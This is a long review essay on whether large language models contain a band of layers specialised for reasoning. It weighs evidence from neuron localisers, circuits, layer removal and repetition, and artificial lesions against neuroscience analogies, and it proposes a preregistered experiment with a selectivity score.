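Before this, researchers had looked for specialised units with contrast localisers, a brain-imaging method that compares activity in two conditions that should differ only in the process of interest. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, the kind of comparison Kean and colleagues used to find people's language areas. They selected the 1% of units that most clearly responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit here is one entry of the residual stream after one layer, so a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units.

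Setting the selected units to zero in ten of the models lowered the average score on three language benchmarks from 73.3% to 44.8%. Silencing the same number of random units lowered it to 70.9%. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" correctly, but with its selected units set to zero it produced strings of "fool".

AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success with reasoning. To find units for demanding thought, they compared activity on 100 hard sums and 100 easy ones. They then removed the top 1% of units and tested ten models on multiple-choice maths. If the units were specialised, removing them should have done more harm on harder questions. This pattern was clear in only three models. In the two models that scored highest, removing random units did slightly more damage than removing the selected ones. Qwen2.5-7B's score, for example, fell from 58.5% to 56.4% without the selected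 units and to 55.9% without random ones. A localiser for social reasoning worked in four of the ten models.

Even the language result may not show specialisation. Hanna and colleagues object that a search for large differences in activity is likely to select units with unusually large activations, which can be up to 20 times those of other units in the same layer. Other researchers have found that rounding the values of such units can ruin a model. Setting an entry of the residual stream to zero also erases everything that earlier layers wrote there. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their damaged models could no longer do any task posed in words, so damage to these units was not selective for language in the way that the injuries of Kean and colleagues' patients were.

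*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, cast further doubt on localisers for reasoning. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters, by removing the most active 1% of units, the least active 1% or a random set. Removing the most active units did not do significantly more damage than removing the least active or random ones. On MATH, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing the most active. On all three tests of social reasoning, units chosen with the arithmetic localiser mattered more than those chosen with the social one.

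These results count against the localisers more than against specialised neurons. A localiser measures only how active a unit is, whereas attribution patching also accounts for the unit's influence on the answer. Hard and easy sums both require arithmetic, so subtracting the activity on one from the activity on the other also discards any unit that all arithmetic uses. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using a wider range of problems and looking more closely at activations inside each layer, and Han and colleagues do both in their experiment.

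Patterns of activity can differ between tasks for other reasons too. *SelectInfer* (2026) reports that the most active 40% of neurons overlap by 59–70% between batches of prompts from the same task, but by only 24–26% between tasks. Its tasks range from everyday physical questions to summarising news articles, so much of the difference could come from the kind of text.

### Circuits that can do the task alone

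Damaging neurons can show that a model needs them for a task, but not that they are enough to do it. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, which are small parts of a model that still perform well when every other part receives activations from a corrupted problem. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on five formal language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they added the most important connections between components until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The circuits contained about 0.7% to 3% of the connections.

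The median overlap was 15% between two formal tasks, 11% between two functional tasks, and 11% between a formal and a functional task. In Llama 3 8B, the circuits for simple arithmetic and for judging which years come later did not overlap especially strongly, although both tasks involve reasoning about numbers. These findings may contradict Han and colleagues' results less than they seem to, because a circuit has to include enough of the model to do the task, which makes it more like their wide selection of neurons than their narrow one. With the top 5% of neurons, overlap within a domain was only 1.4 times the overlap between domains, which is about the ratio of 15 to 11. The comparison is loose, because one study counts connections and the other neurons.

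Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. They scored each circuit as

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the performance of the full model, m_C that of the circuit, and m_∅ that of the model when the whole input is corrupted. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. It was only 0.01 or 0.05 when one task was formal and the other functional, depending on which task supplied the circuit. The scores are all low, but when an algorithm grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a group of their own.

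Every circuit also included the feed-forward part of every layer, which Hanna and colleagues call a backbone. This is evidence against any of these tasks being confined to one band of layers. However, each feed-forward part contains many neurons, and two tasks that share one could still use different neurons within it, as Han and colleagues' results suggest.

### Artificial aphasias

Attention and the feed-forward part may also do different jobs within the same layer. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged them separately in five models with about 1 billion parameters. In each experiment, they set a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. They then tested the model on describing scenes, understanding words and sentences, and repeating phrases. An AI system checked 112,426 of the outputs for symptoms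 of aphasia.

Feed-forward damage caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses and attention damage in 56.8%, but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward damage led to more vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage led to relatively more problems with fluency and word forms. The differences totalled only a few percentage points, but they persisted when Roll and colleagues matched the two kinds of damage for severity. Removing the whole layer would have combined the two effects.

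The symptoms also varied with depth. Damage to early layers caused more problems with grammar and meaning, while false starts and hesitations were most common with damage about 60% of the way up. Past about 70%, damage had almost no effect. This gives some support to the idea that stages of processing occur at different depths, and the early position of grammar agrees with Han and colleagues' finding about language neurons. But early damage also disturbs every later layer, damaging a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model produced no detectable symptoms, and none of the prompts tested reasoning.

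The comparison with patients is a reason to be cautious about borrowing names from neurology. The damaged models got stuck repeating themselves in 43% of outputs, compared with 11% of the texts from people. In a smaller set labelled by experts, 50 of 306 human texts and none of the 255 model texts matched the pattern of a classical aphasia.

### Necessary without being selective

A rough calculation shows why removing layers could not have revealed the division that Han and colleagues report. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top 0.1% for a task is about 2,294 neurons. If these were spread evenly over half of the 80 layers, each of those layers would contain about 57 of them among its 28,672 neurons. Removing one of those layers would disable the 57 for arithmetic, a similar number for grammar, and everything else the layer does. Arithmetic accuracy might therefore collapse even if the layer had no special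 connection to arithmetic.

The same problem affects any method that treats a layer as one unit, such as repeating the layer or copying its weights into another model. A band can therefore be necessary for reasoning without being selective for it. Han and colleagues did not remove whole layers, so they did not directly show that these layers are necessary. But if neurons for several domains are mixed throughout a band, the band is the wrong unit to test for selectivity.

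The neurons don't form a single reasoning system either, because formal, physical and social reasoning had largely separate top neurons. The study covered only feed-forward neurons, so we don't know from it whether the three share attention heads. The heads that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues identified could gather information for every domain, and different neurons could then process it.

The problems were also short. A few required two or three operations, such as 149 + 577 + 205, but none required the long chains of dependent steps that the band hypothesis is often meant to explain. A model could have separate neurons for simple sums and simple physical facts and still use a shared mechanism to plan long solutions.

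### A band for demanding thought

The best defence of the band view is that an area can serve demanding thought in general, somewhat as the brain's multiple demand network does. Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, combined three kinds of task in 449 people and found that the network's core consists of 10 of the 180 areas in each hemisphere. In a study of 52 people, *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, the multiple demand network responded to both sentences and made-up words once people had a task to do, while the language areas responded robustly to sentences in every condition.

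Brain damage also provides some evidence. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on a difficult test of pattern reasoning, and found that only patients with damage to the frontal lobes were impaired. The multiple demand network also serves tasks other than reasoning, and neuroscientists do not dismiss it for that, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss a band of layers for that reason alone.

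Finding separate neurons for different tasks does not refute this reply. Functional MRI measures small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of cells. A block that responds to both arithmetic and memory tasks could contain different cells for each, just as a layer seems to contain different neurons. At the resolution of a brain scan, Han and colleagues' mid-to-late layers might look like a multiple demand area. Some models also have neurons that serve many tasks. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) found that in two Gemma models, at least 5% of the most influential neurons were common to all seven tasks tested. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, one task shared almost none of its neurons with the others.

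The analogy has weaknesses, though, because the proposed band is a single area and the multiple demand network is made up of several. The network's core areas are spread across the frontal and parietal lobes and the insula, and *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* describes strong correlations between them at rest despite the distances.

The models' domains also match brain networks less exactly than Han and colleagues imply. They assigned logic problems, including syllogisms, to the multiple demand network, but Kean and colleagues found that syllogisms do not engage it. According to *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects*, it is also an open question whether physical reasoning in people relies on dedicated or general resources.

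A band of layers for demanding thought should matter more as tasks get harder. Neuroscientists test brain regions for this by giving people an easy and a hard version of the same task, a design that *Structure, function and connectivity fingerprints of the frontal eye field* describes for several kinds of memory, attention and arithmetic tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ten models and found it in three, but they removed scattered units rather than whole layers. Han and colleagues' results are also inconclusive. Neurons for seemingly undemanding tasks, such as choosing between "man" and "men", occupy the same layers as neurons for arithmetic. That would count against a band for demanding thought, but the models were about equally accurate on both kinds of task, so the two may be equally hard for them.

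Even if the reply is right, it gives up the claim that the band is selective for reasoning and describes a general-purpose stage instead.

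## Do the methods point to the same layers?

If one band of layers does a model's reasoning, different methods should find it in about the same place. But the reported positions range from a model's third layer to its last.

The table gives each position as a percentage of depth because models have different numbers of layers. Each layer counts as an equal share of the depth, so layers 45 to 51 of an 80-layer model, counting from 0, run from 56% to 65%. If a study counted from 1, its position would shift by about four points at most. In the newest sweep, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated and skipped every block of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B (*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*).

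| Method | Study | Model (total layers) | Task | Layers (depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Ng | Qwen2-72B (80) | Arithmetic without working, predicting emotions | 45–51 (56–65%) |
| Repetition | Ng | GLM-4.7 (92) | Arithmetic without working | 35–45 (38–50%) |
| Repetition | dnhkng (Ng) | Qwen3.5-27B (64) | Arithmetic without working, predicting emotions | 26–33 (41–53%) |
| Repetition | Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (36) | Multiple-choice questions | 18–22 (50–64%) |
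| Repetition | Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26) | Ambiguous pronouns | 10–13 (38–54%) |
| Repetition | xlayn | Devstral-24B (40) | Logic puzzles | 12–14 (30–38%) |
| Repetition | Panuganti | Phi-4 (40) | Short reasoning test | 6–10 (15–28%) |
| Repetition | Panuganti | Qwen2.5-32B (64) | Short reasoning test | 7–9 (11–16%) |
| Repetition | Panuganti | Qwen2.5-7B (28) | Short reasoning test | 3–5 (11–21%) |
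| Repetition | Panuganti | Mistral 7B (32) | Short reasoning test | 2–4 (6–16%) |
| Activation statistics | Panuganti | Nine models (22–40) | Any text | About 10–25% and 85–100% |
| Removal | Nepal and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B (28) | Written maths | 23 (82–86%) |
| Removal | Nepal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Written maths | 15 and 18 (47–50% and 56–59%) |
| Removal | Song and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (36) | Written maths | 6, 23 and 35 (17–19%, 64–67% and 97–100%) |
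| Removal | *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28) | Written maths without images | 19–27 (68–100%) |
| Change after reasoning training | Lee and colleagues | Llama (32) | Maths | 15–22 (47–72%) |
| Head interactions | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B (36) | Written maths | 11–23 (31–67%) |
| Head interactions | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models | Mixed prompts | Middle, no exact borders |
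| Neurons | Han and colleagues | Six models of 24–123 billion parameters | Short problems in four domains | Middle to late, no exact borders |

### How often bands overlap by chance

A 7-layer band can start in 74 places in an 80-layer model, so two such bands have 74 × 74 = 5,476 possible placements. They share at least one layer in 920 of these (17%) and coincide exactly in 1.4%. If two methods picked the same seven layers, that would be strong evidence that something distinctive happens there.

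Two wide bands will usually overlap, even when placed at random. In an 80-layer model, a 40-layer band can start in 41 places, which gives 1,681 ordered pairs of bands. Only two of these pairs have no layers in common, with one band filling the first half of the model and the other filling the second. In 75% of the pairs, the bands share at least 20 layers. So if two methods each pick out a broad middle region, those regions will overlap whether or not the methods have found the same thing.

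The best repeated blocks are narrow enough for a rough test of whether they overlap more often than chance would predict. The table has ten of them, and 12 of the 45 possible pairs overlap when position is measured as a fraction of each model's depth. If blocks of the same widths were placed at random, about 10 pairs would overlap.

Nine of the ten blocks fall into two groups, five between 38% and 65% of the way up and four in the first 28%. Devstral's block lies between the groups. All four early blocks come from Panuganti's paper, so the type of test may explain the grouping. Panuganti also tried only every fifth starting layer in Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral, the second-best block was in the middle, at layers 17 to 19. It gained 29 points on the reasoning test, compared with 41 for the best block. If the test had 17 questions, as the scores suggest, that 12-point gap is two questions.

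### Several methods, one model

Different models could perform the same function at different depths, so a fairer test compares methods within one model. Of the four methods in the table for Qwen3-8B, head interactions and layer removal both used GSM8K. Of the three layers that Song and colleagues found most damaging to remove, only layer 23 lies in the region that Zhang and colleagues identified, at its edge. That region covers 13 of the 36 layers, so on average about one of three randomly chosen layers would fall inside it.

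The best block to repeat, layers 18 to 22, lies entirely within Zhang and colleagues' region, but a five-layer block placed at random would do so 28% of the time. Panuganti's method predicted layers 8 to 10 and 33 to 35 for this model, none of which are in the best block.

Westerhoff and colleagues found better agreement between methods on where the borders lie. They compared the layers by converting the residual stream at each one into next-token probabilities. The probabilities changed sharply at layer 6, and accuracy collapsed when they repeated or skipped a block of layers that spanned it. From about layer 25, the layers resembled one another, and skipping some of them did little harm. Song and colleagues' removal test also identified layer 6.

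This is closer to the evidence that neuroscientists look for, but the measurements are not fully independent, because layers with similar contents should tolerate repetition better whatever their function. The borders also enclose about 19 layers, more than half the model, and no comparison with an equally hard task links those layers to reasoning. Those layers could be a general-purpose middle stage.

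The late border is less certain, because removing layer 35 badly hurt the model's written maths. The scoring could explain this. Westerhoff and colleagues score MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from the probabilities of the answer letters, so errors can't accumulate as they can in written maths.

In Qwen2.5-7B, removal and repetition both suggest that layer 23 is important for maths. Removing it does the most damage. Panuganti found that repeating a three-layer block starting at layer 23 lowered the arithmetic score by 33%, while repeating layers 3 to 5 raised it by 5.6%. Layer 23 may perform a calculation that should run only once, in which case a search for the best block to repeat would miss it.

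### Different tasks or different methods?

Some disagreements come from the choice of task. Ng, writing as dnhkng, also repeated single layers of Qwen3.5-27B up to eight times. Arithmetic scores improved most when layer 10 ran three times. Scores on the emotion test improved most when layer 27 ran twice, but this made arithmetic worse. The kind of maths can matter too. When Lee and colleagues switched to competition problems, their spans moved in most models.

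Other disagreements remain even when the task stays the same. In Song and colleagues' MMLU tests, only the scoring method that required written answers, one of three, made middle and deep layers look important. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, skipping layers pointed to the last third of the model, but reinforcement learning changed the weights most in the middle third. That study tested reasoning on text-only maths, so it doesn't show whether visual problems depend on the same layers.

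The search procedure can also determine how large the useful blocks appear to be. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) looks for a separate "program" for each question, meaning a set of layers to skip or repeat that makes the model answer correctly. In its successful programs, 57.7% of the segments were a single layer long. When Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the study with their own search, the share was 21–38% in five of six models. With the original search and data, it was 70–81% in the four models they tested. They think the shares differ because the original search can edit several layers at once only in its first step.

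The choice of task therefore explains part of the disagreement, but probably not the largest part. In Qwen3-8B, two methods applied to the same maths benchmark agree no better than chance.

### Unbroken bands and scattered layers

No published study seems to have compared an unbroken band of layers with the same number of scattered layers on reasoning, with both sets chosen fairly. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether the layers in a band work as a unit or just happen to be adjacent.

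Ng's work on Qwen3.5-27B comes closest. He used small tests to shortlist 397 settings, then retested them on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social situations. The shortlist included single blocks, combinations of blocks, single layers repeated several times, and scattered layers. The best setting repeated layers 26 to 33, with a combined gain of 0.129 on the two tests, each scored out of 1. At every size, the best setting was an unbroken block.

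However, repeating layer 33 alone gained 0.112, so the other seven layers added very little. This is hard to reconcile with Ng's theory that a circuit works only as a whole. He also tested all 2,080 unbroken blocks in the 64-layer model, but only a small fraction of the roughly 4.4 billion possible sets of eight layers. He used a statistical model trained on his earlier results to choose which of the more unusual settings to test. One of these, repeating layers 19, 43 and 51, gained 0.115 on the small tests. Repeating layers 31 to 33 gained 0.118 on the larger tests, but the questions were different, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

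The second round of testing also shows how much luck can affect a search. The best combination of blocks gained 0.240 on the small tests, nearly twice as much as any setting gained on the larger tests.

*Evolving Loop Programs* (2026) reports that repeating two separate blocks of Qwen3-4B raised average accuracy by 1.67 percentage points and beat repeating one block. But the two-block version also changed how the repeated output updates the residual stream, so the second block may not be the reason it did better.

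Westerhoff and colleagues' results count more directly against a single band. They ranked programs for Qwen3-8B by how many maths questions each one solved. Each of the top 25, apart from the unmodified model, skipped or repeated one unbroken block of layers, and these blocks were in many different parts of the model. Their spread is more informative than the fact that they were unbroken, because the search built its programs from unbroken blocks of up to four layers. No single program solved clearly more questions than the unmodified model, except in Qwen3-32B, where some programs helped the model answer before a length limit cut it off. Different programs helped with different questions.

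Wrong answers that were close to the right one were about 1.5 times as likely to be fixable by some program. The researchers suggest that most programs slightly adjust an answer the model has nearly reached rather than add new reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, the successful programs for harder questions repeated layers across more of the stack. If reasoning were confined to a single band, we would expect more repetition within that band instead.

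Studies that remove layers have compared consecutive and scattered groups, but not on reasoning. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) prunes consecutive layers. Pruning 20% of Llama 3 70B this way kept 95.3% of the model's average performance on general benchmarks, more than any competing method. This suggests that dispensable layers can be adjacent, but not whether indispensable ones are. Usama and Jung's compression of Qwen2.5-7B favoured non-consecutive groups, but they measured text prediction and did not test maths.

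### Size, family and training

Ng expects a reasoning region to become more distinct as models grow. Han and colleagues did not find this trend in their six large models. Important neurons overlapped 3.5 times as much within domains as between them in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, 5.9 times as much in a 32-billion OLMo model and 4.3 times as much in a 123-billion Mistral model. Between the 32- and 72-billion versions of Qwen2.5, the ratio fell from 4.8 to 4.1. Ng could still be right about smaller models, since the study tested only one, GPT-2, which could hardly do the reasoning tasks.

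The pattern of which tasks share neurons was much more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between models. The models therefore seem to divide up tasks in similar ways, even though studies of layers place the critical layers at different depths. Even two 64-layer Qwen models differ in which block of layers is best to repeat, with layers 7 to 9 best in one and layers 26 to 33 best in the other.

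Pre-training seems to have more effect than later training on which layers a model relies on. Kapl and colleagues compared models with the same final depth but different training methods. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training, or that reused a block of layers throughout, relied more on their late layers than a standard model did. On a task that requires tracking the values of variables, predictions read out at successive layers stopped improving earlier in the standard model. By contrast, Song and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning still depended most on its early and middle layers, as the original did.

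### What this says about the strongest closed models

All these results come from models whose weights are public. The largest model in the neuron study has 123 billion parameters. GLM-4.7 is larger but uses only part of its network for each token. Outside researchers cannot run the same experiments on the strongest closed models of late 2026, because the companies do not release the weights.

The findings most likely to apply to closed models are those that hold across several open model families, such as the need for the first layers and the use of different neurons for different kinds of task. The exact layer positions are unlikely to apply, since they differ even between open models.

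The closed models may also use their depth differently. GPT-6 Astra can solve much longer maths problems without written working than earlier models could, so it must do more of the calculation within its forward passes. A model that has learned to do this might carry out successive steps in successively deeper layers, as Csordás and colleagues' small arithmetic models did and Llama 3.1 70B apparently did not. It could then have a clearer division between layers than any model in the table.

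Some models also reuse layers. *Evolving Loop Programs* includes tests of Dory1.0-4B, an open model trained to run its layers in a loop. A looped layer runs several times in one forward pass, so its position in the stack doesn't show when it runs. If a closed model uses loops, even a well-supported reasoning band in an ordinary transformer would be a poor guide to where that model reasons.

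## What experiment would establish a functional area for reasoning?

The methods locate reasoning in different layers, partly because the studies used different tasks, controls and scoring. An experiment that fixed these choices in advance could at least show whether one model has a reasoning band. It would have to test all five claims in the band hypothesis: that the band is necessary, selective, unbroken, sharply bordered and in the same place for different kinds of reasoning.

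### Published standards for circuits

Researchers who look for circuits already have standards for claims of this kind. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set out three in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The circuit alone should do the task as well as the full model, the model should be unable to do the task without the circuit, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. They turned these standards into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. The two circuits programmed into a model by hand passed every test. Of the four discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one and two passed none. In a circuit for choosing a later year, about half of the connections were unnecessary.

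Shi and colleagues also propose easier tests, in which a circuit only has to beat a certain share of random circuits of the same size, such as 90%. But they conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit. For two circuits, replacing activations with those from an altered prompt did more damage when they replaced only the circuit's activations than when they replaced the whole model's.

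*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits. It fixes the altered version of every problem, includes random circuits as a baseline and keeps a private test set. It scores circuits at ten sizes, so a method's result doesn't depend on one favourable size. One score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and a perfect 1, so lower is better. On arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best method scored 0.00.

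These standards apply to one task at a time. A general-purpose middle stage could meet them for both maths and grammar, so a test of the band hypothesis also needs control tasks.

### The tasks

The experiment needs a definition of reasoning that researchers can apply to individual questions. One option is to say that a question requires reasoning if the model could not have memorised the answer and can reach it only by combining two or more facts in the prompt. Some published tasks would not meet this definition. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) classes as reasoning a task in which the prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and the model has to name the continent Paris is in. Any large model could answer that question without being given either fact.

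Made-up names stop a model from relying on memory, but they don't rule out other shortcuts. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, used a deduction task about invented categories. In an early version, a rule that answered "true" whenever the category in the question appeared in the prompt got all 800 questions right. When they removed this shortcut, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 73.6%.

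The reasoning tasks should include logic, arithmetic and chained facts, because all three should depend on the same band if the hypothesis is true. The control tasks could be finding a word in a long list, judging grammar and recalling obscure facts. Researchers can adjust the difficulty, for example by lengthening the list, until the intact model scores about 80% on every task. Every answer should be one token long, with no written working, so that an early error cannot cause later ones. A second round could compare long solutions with copying tasks of the same length.

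Every task should also use the same answer labels. Kean and Boix-Adsera found directions in the residual stream near the end of Qwen3-8B that the model needed for logic questions with answers labeled 1 and 2. Removing these directions cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions to 0% when the answers were labeled 1 and 2, but did not reduce it when the same questions used A and B, so the directions evidently helped the model produce the digits.

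### Finding the band and freezing its borders

The researchers would locate the band using only one set of logic problems. They would then keep its borders fixed and test it on new logic problems, arithmetic and questions that require chaining facts. Using new problems avoids circular analysis, and including other tasks tests whether different kinds of reasoning occur in the same layers.

Results can be much weaker on new data than on the data used to select components. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) selected neurons that responded to particular concepts. In one model, the neurons separated their concept from others by about 6 standard deviations on the selection data, but only by about 2 on new data. Combining several searches may make the choice of components more stable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition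 based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the most successful approaches to finding circuits included combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects.

The researchers also need to choose the settings of the analysis in advance. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for a circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The task was to work out which of two people receives an object. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 48% placed it mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones. The choice of score made the biggest difference. Even among circuits of equal size, two combinations gave different locations 27% of the time. The study covered only one small model and one task, but it shows how easily an analyst could find a band in the expected place.

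### The selectivity score

Suppose the search in a 36-layer model picks layers 16 to 21. The researchers replace the output of those six layers with its average and measure the losses. They then do the same with control bands of equal width that don't overlap the chosen band or include the first two or last two layers. There are 16 such bands.

The selectivity score is the extra loss on reasoning from removing the band instead of a control band, minus the same difference on the control tasks:

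S = (band's loss on reasoning − control band's loss on reasoning) − (band's loss on control tasks − control band's loss on control tasks)

If removing the band lowers reasoning performance by 40 points and language performance by 5, while removing the control band lowers each by 10, the score is (40 − 10) − (5 − 10) = 35. If removing the band instead lowers both by 40 points, the score is (40 − 10) − (40 − 10) = 0, despite the large loss in reasoning.

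| Invented case | Band: reasoning | Band: language | Control band: reasoning | Control band: language | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective band | 40 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| General damage | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reasoning tasks that any damage disrupts | 40 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Control band that serves language | 10 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 35 |

In the third case, the band's own losses would suggest strong selectivity if compared alone, but most of the gap between them appears whichever layers are removed. The last case also scores 35, although removing the band hardly affects reasoning. Researchers should therefore report all four losses as well as the score, and use many control bands. Jamaa and colleagues, for example, repeated their random selection of units 15 times in each model.

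The score is noisy because it combines four accuracies. If each accuracy is near 50% and comes from a separate set of n questions, the standard error is about 100/√n points, or 18 points with 30 questions per task and 3 points with 1,000. Using the same questions for every band usually reduces the error.

A second band or component with the opposite pattern would complete a double dissociation. Fartale and colleagues report one in Qwen2.5-7B. Disabling their reasoning components lowered accuracy by 14 points on reasoning and 3 on recall, while disabling their recall components lowered it by 2 and 15, giving selectivity scores of 11 for reasoning and 13 for recall. Disabling an equal number of random components lowered accuracy by 2 points on each. But there were only 30 questions of each kind, so 14 points is about four questions. The layers they identified as consistently specialised for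 reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, which don't form a single band.

### Ceilings and log-odds

If the two tasks start at different accuracies, general damage can look selective when measured by accuracy. An alternative is to use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p, which are 0 at 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 100%.

Suppose the intact model gets 99% on language and 80% on reasoning, and removing the band lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 2 on both. Accuracy falls to 93% on language and 35% on reasoning. If removing the control band has no effect on either task, the selectivity score is 39 points when computed from accuracy and 0 when computed from log-odds.

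Starting both tasks at the same accuracy largely removes this conflict. If both tasks start at 90% in the first invented case, the score is 35 points in accuracy and 1.7 in log-odds, so both measures indicate a selective band. Researchers should report both measures and treat conflicting results as inconclusive.

A ceiling also hides spare capacity. Two control tasks might both start at 100%, although one could absorb much more damage than the other before the score fell. Kean and Boix-Adsera's models scored 100% on recalling words from a list, so that task could have missed moderate damage. Floors cause the opposite problem, because a model cannot fall much below chance on a multiple-choice test. Kean and Boix-Adsera correct for different chance levels when they keep only part of a layer's activations:

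(accuracy after the change − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

This makes tasks with different numbers of options easier to compare, but does nothing about spare capacity.

### Borders and scattered layers

To test the borders, the researchers would move each one by a layer in both directions and recalculate the score. If layers 16 to 21 are a real unit, leaving out layer 16 or 21 should clearly lower the score, while adding layer 15 or 22 should not raise it. The drops should also be larger than those from moving the edges of control bands.

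This is close to the minimality test that Shi and colleagues propose. They add a random path to a circuit, remove one of the new connections, and measure how much performance changes. A connection in the original circuit counts as necessary only if removing it changes performance more. The equivalent test for a band compares the effect of removing each of its layers with the effect of removing the layers just outside it.

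The next comparison is between the band and six scattered layers. A 36-layer model has 31 unbroken bands of six layers but 1,947,792 possible sets of six. Testing only a few random sets would favor the band, while searching all the sets would make a high score by chance much more likely for the scattered layers. A fairer method is to search for good scattered sets on the same logic problems, with the same number of trials as the search for the band, and then compare the best set with the band on new problems. If the scattered layers score as high, the band's layers do not need to be adjacent.

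Han and colleagues' results suggest that the specialised unit is smaller than a layer. The researchers should therefore also compare the effect of removing the band's most important neurons for reasoning with the effect of removing an equal number of its other neurons.

### Transplanting activations

Activation patching, which transplants activations from one problem to another, can test whether the band supplies the result of a reasoning step.

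In an addition example from Mueller and colleagues, a model is working on 17 + 25, where the units add up to 12 and it must carry a 1. The researchers replace the activations thought to represent the carried digit with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If they have found the right activations, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Locating even this single digit is difficult. With one trained method, the models gave the predicted answer in at most 65% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma 2 2B, even at the best layer.

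For a band, the transplant should include only what its layers add to the residual stream. Copying the whole stream would also copy everything that earlier layers wrote, so the answer might change even if the band did nothing. Suppose the model is working on 17 × 6 − 4 and receives the band's contribution from 10 × 9 − 7. There are several possible answers:

- 98 if the transplant has no effect.
- 83 if the band supplied the other problem's final answer.
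- 86 if it supplied the product, 90, and later layers subtracted 4.

An answer of 86 would be good evidence that the band supplies an intermediate result, provided transplants from control bands rarely produce that answer. But the band might only pass on a product that earlier layers calculated. A linear classifier cannot multiply, so if it can read the product from the stream leaving the band but not from the stream entering it, the band probably calculated the product.

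A middle band of layers can be sufficient for reasoning only in a limited sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. No middle band could meet this definition, because the model needs its early layers to read the problem and its last layers to choose a token.

### The closest existing experiment

Kean and Boix-Adsera have already combined several of these tests. At each of 15 depths, they searched for the fewest directions in the residual stream that would let a model judge syllogisms when everything else in it was replaced by an average. Two of 4,096 directions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of Gemma 4 12B.

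| Condition, averaged over the two models | Familiar wordings | New wordings | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Only these directions kept | 99% | 96% | 96% |
| Only these directions removed | 51% | 50% | 51% |

Removing the directions barely affected factual knowledge, word recall or arithmetic, and keeping only these directions reduced performance on the control tasks to chance (50%) or below. This is strong evidence of selectivity, and it holds for wordings the search did not use.

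This evidence does not establish a band, however. One or two directions are enough to represent the verdict "valid" or "invalid", which earlier layers could have worked out. Classifiers could read the verdict almost perfectly by layer 21 of Qwen3-8B. The number of directions needed also falls with depth, as one would expect if the model gradually condenses an argument into a verdict. Removing these directions hurt performance on the multi-step deduction task, but so did keeping only these directions. Longer deductions therefore seem to need both these directions and others.

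### Repeating the experiment

If position made no difference, a band with no special role in reasoning would still rank first against 16 control bands about 6% of the time, so a test on one model would not meet the usual 5% standard. The chance of it ranking first in two separately trained models is about 0.3%. Fine-tuned versions of one model would not count as separate.

Results can also differ between model families. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares removing attention heads that have logical roles with removing random heads without such roles. In Qwen3, removing the heads with logical roles consistently did more harm. In Llama 3.1, removing eight heads did about as much damage as removing more, and the roles did not separate cleanly. In Mistral, removing random heads was also very harmful.

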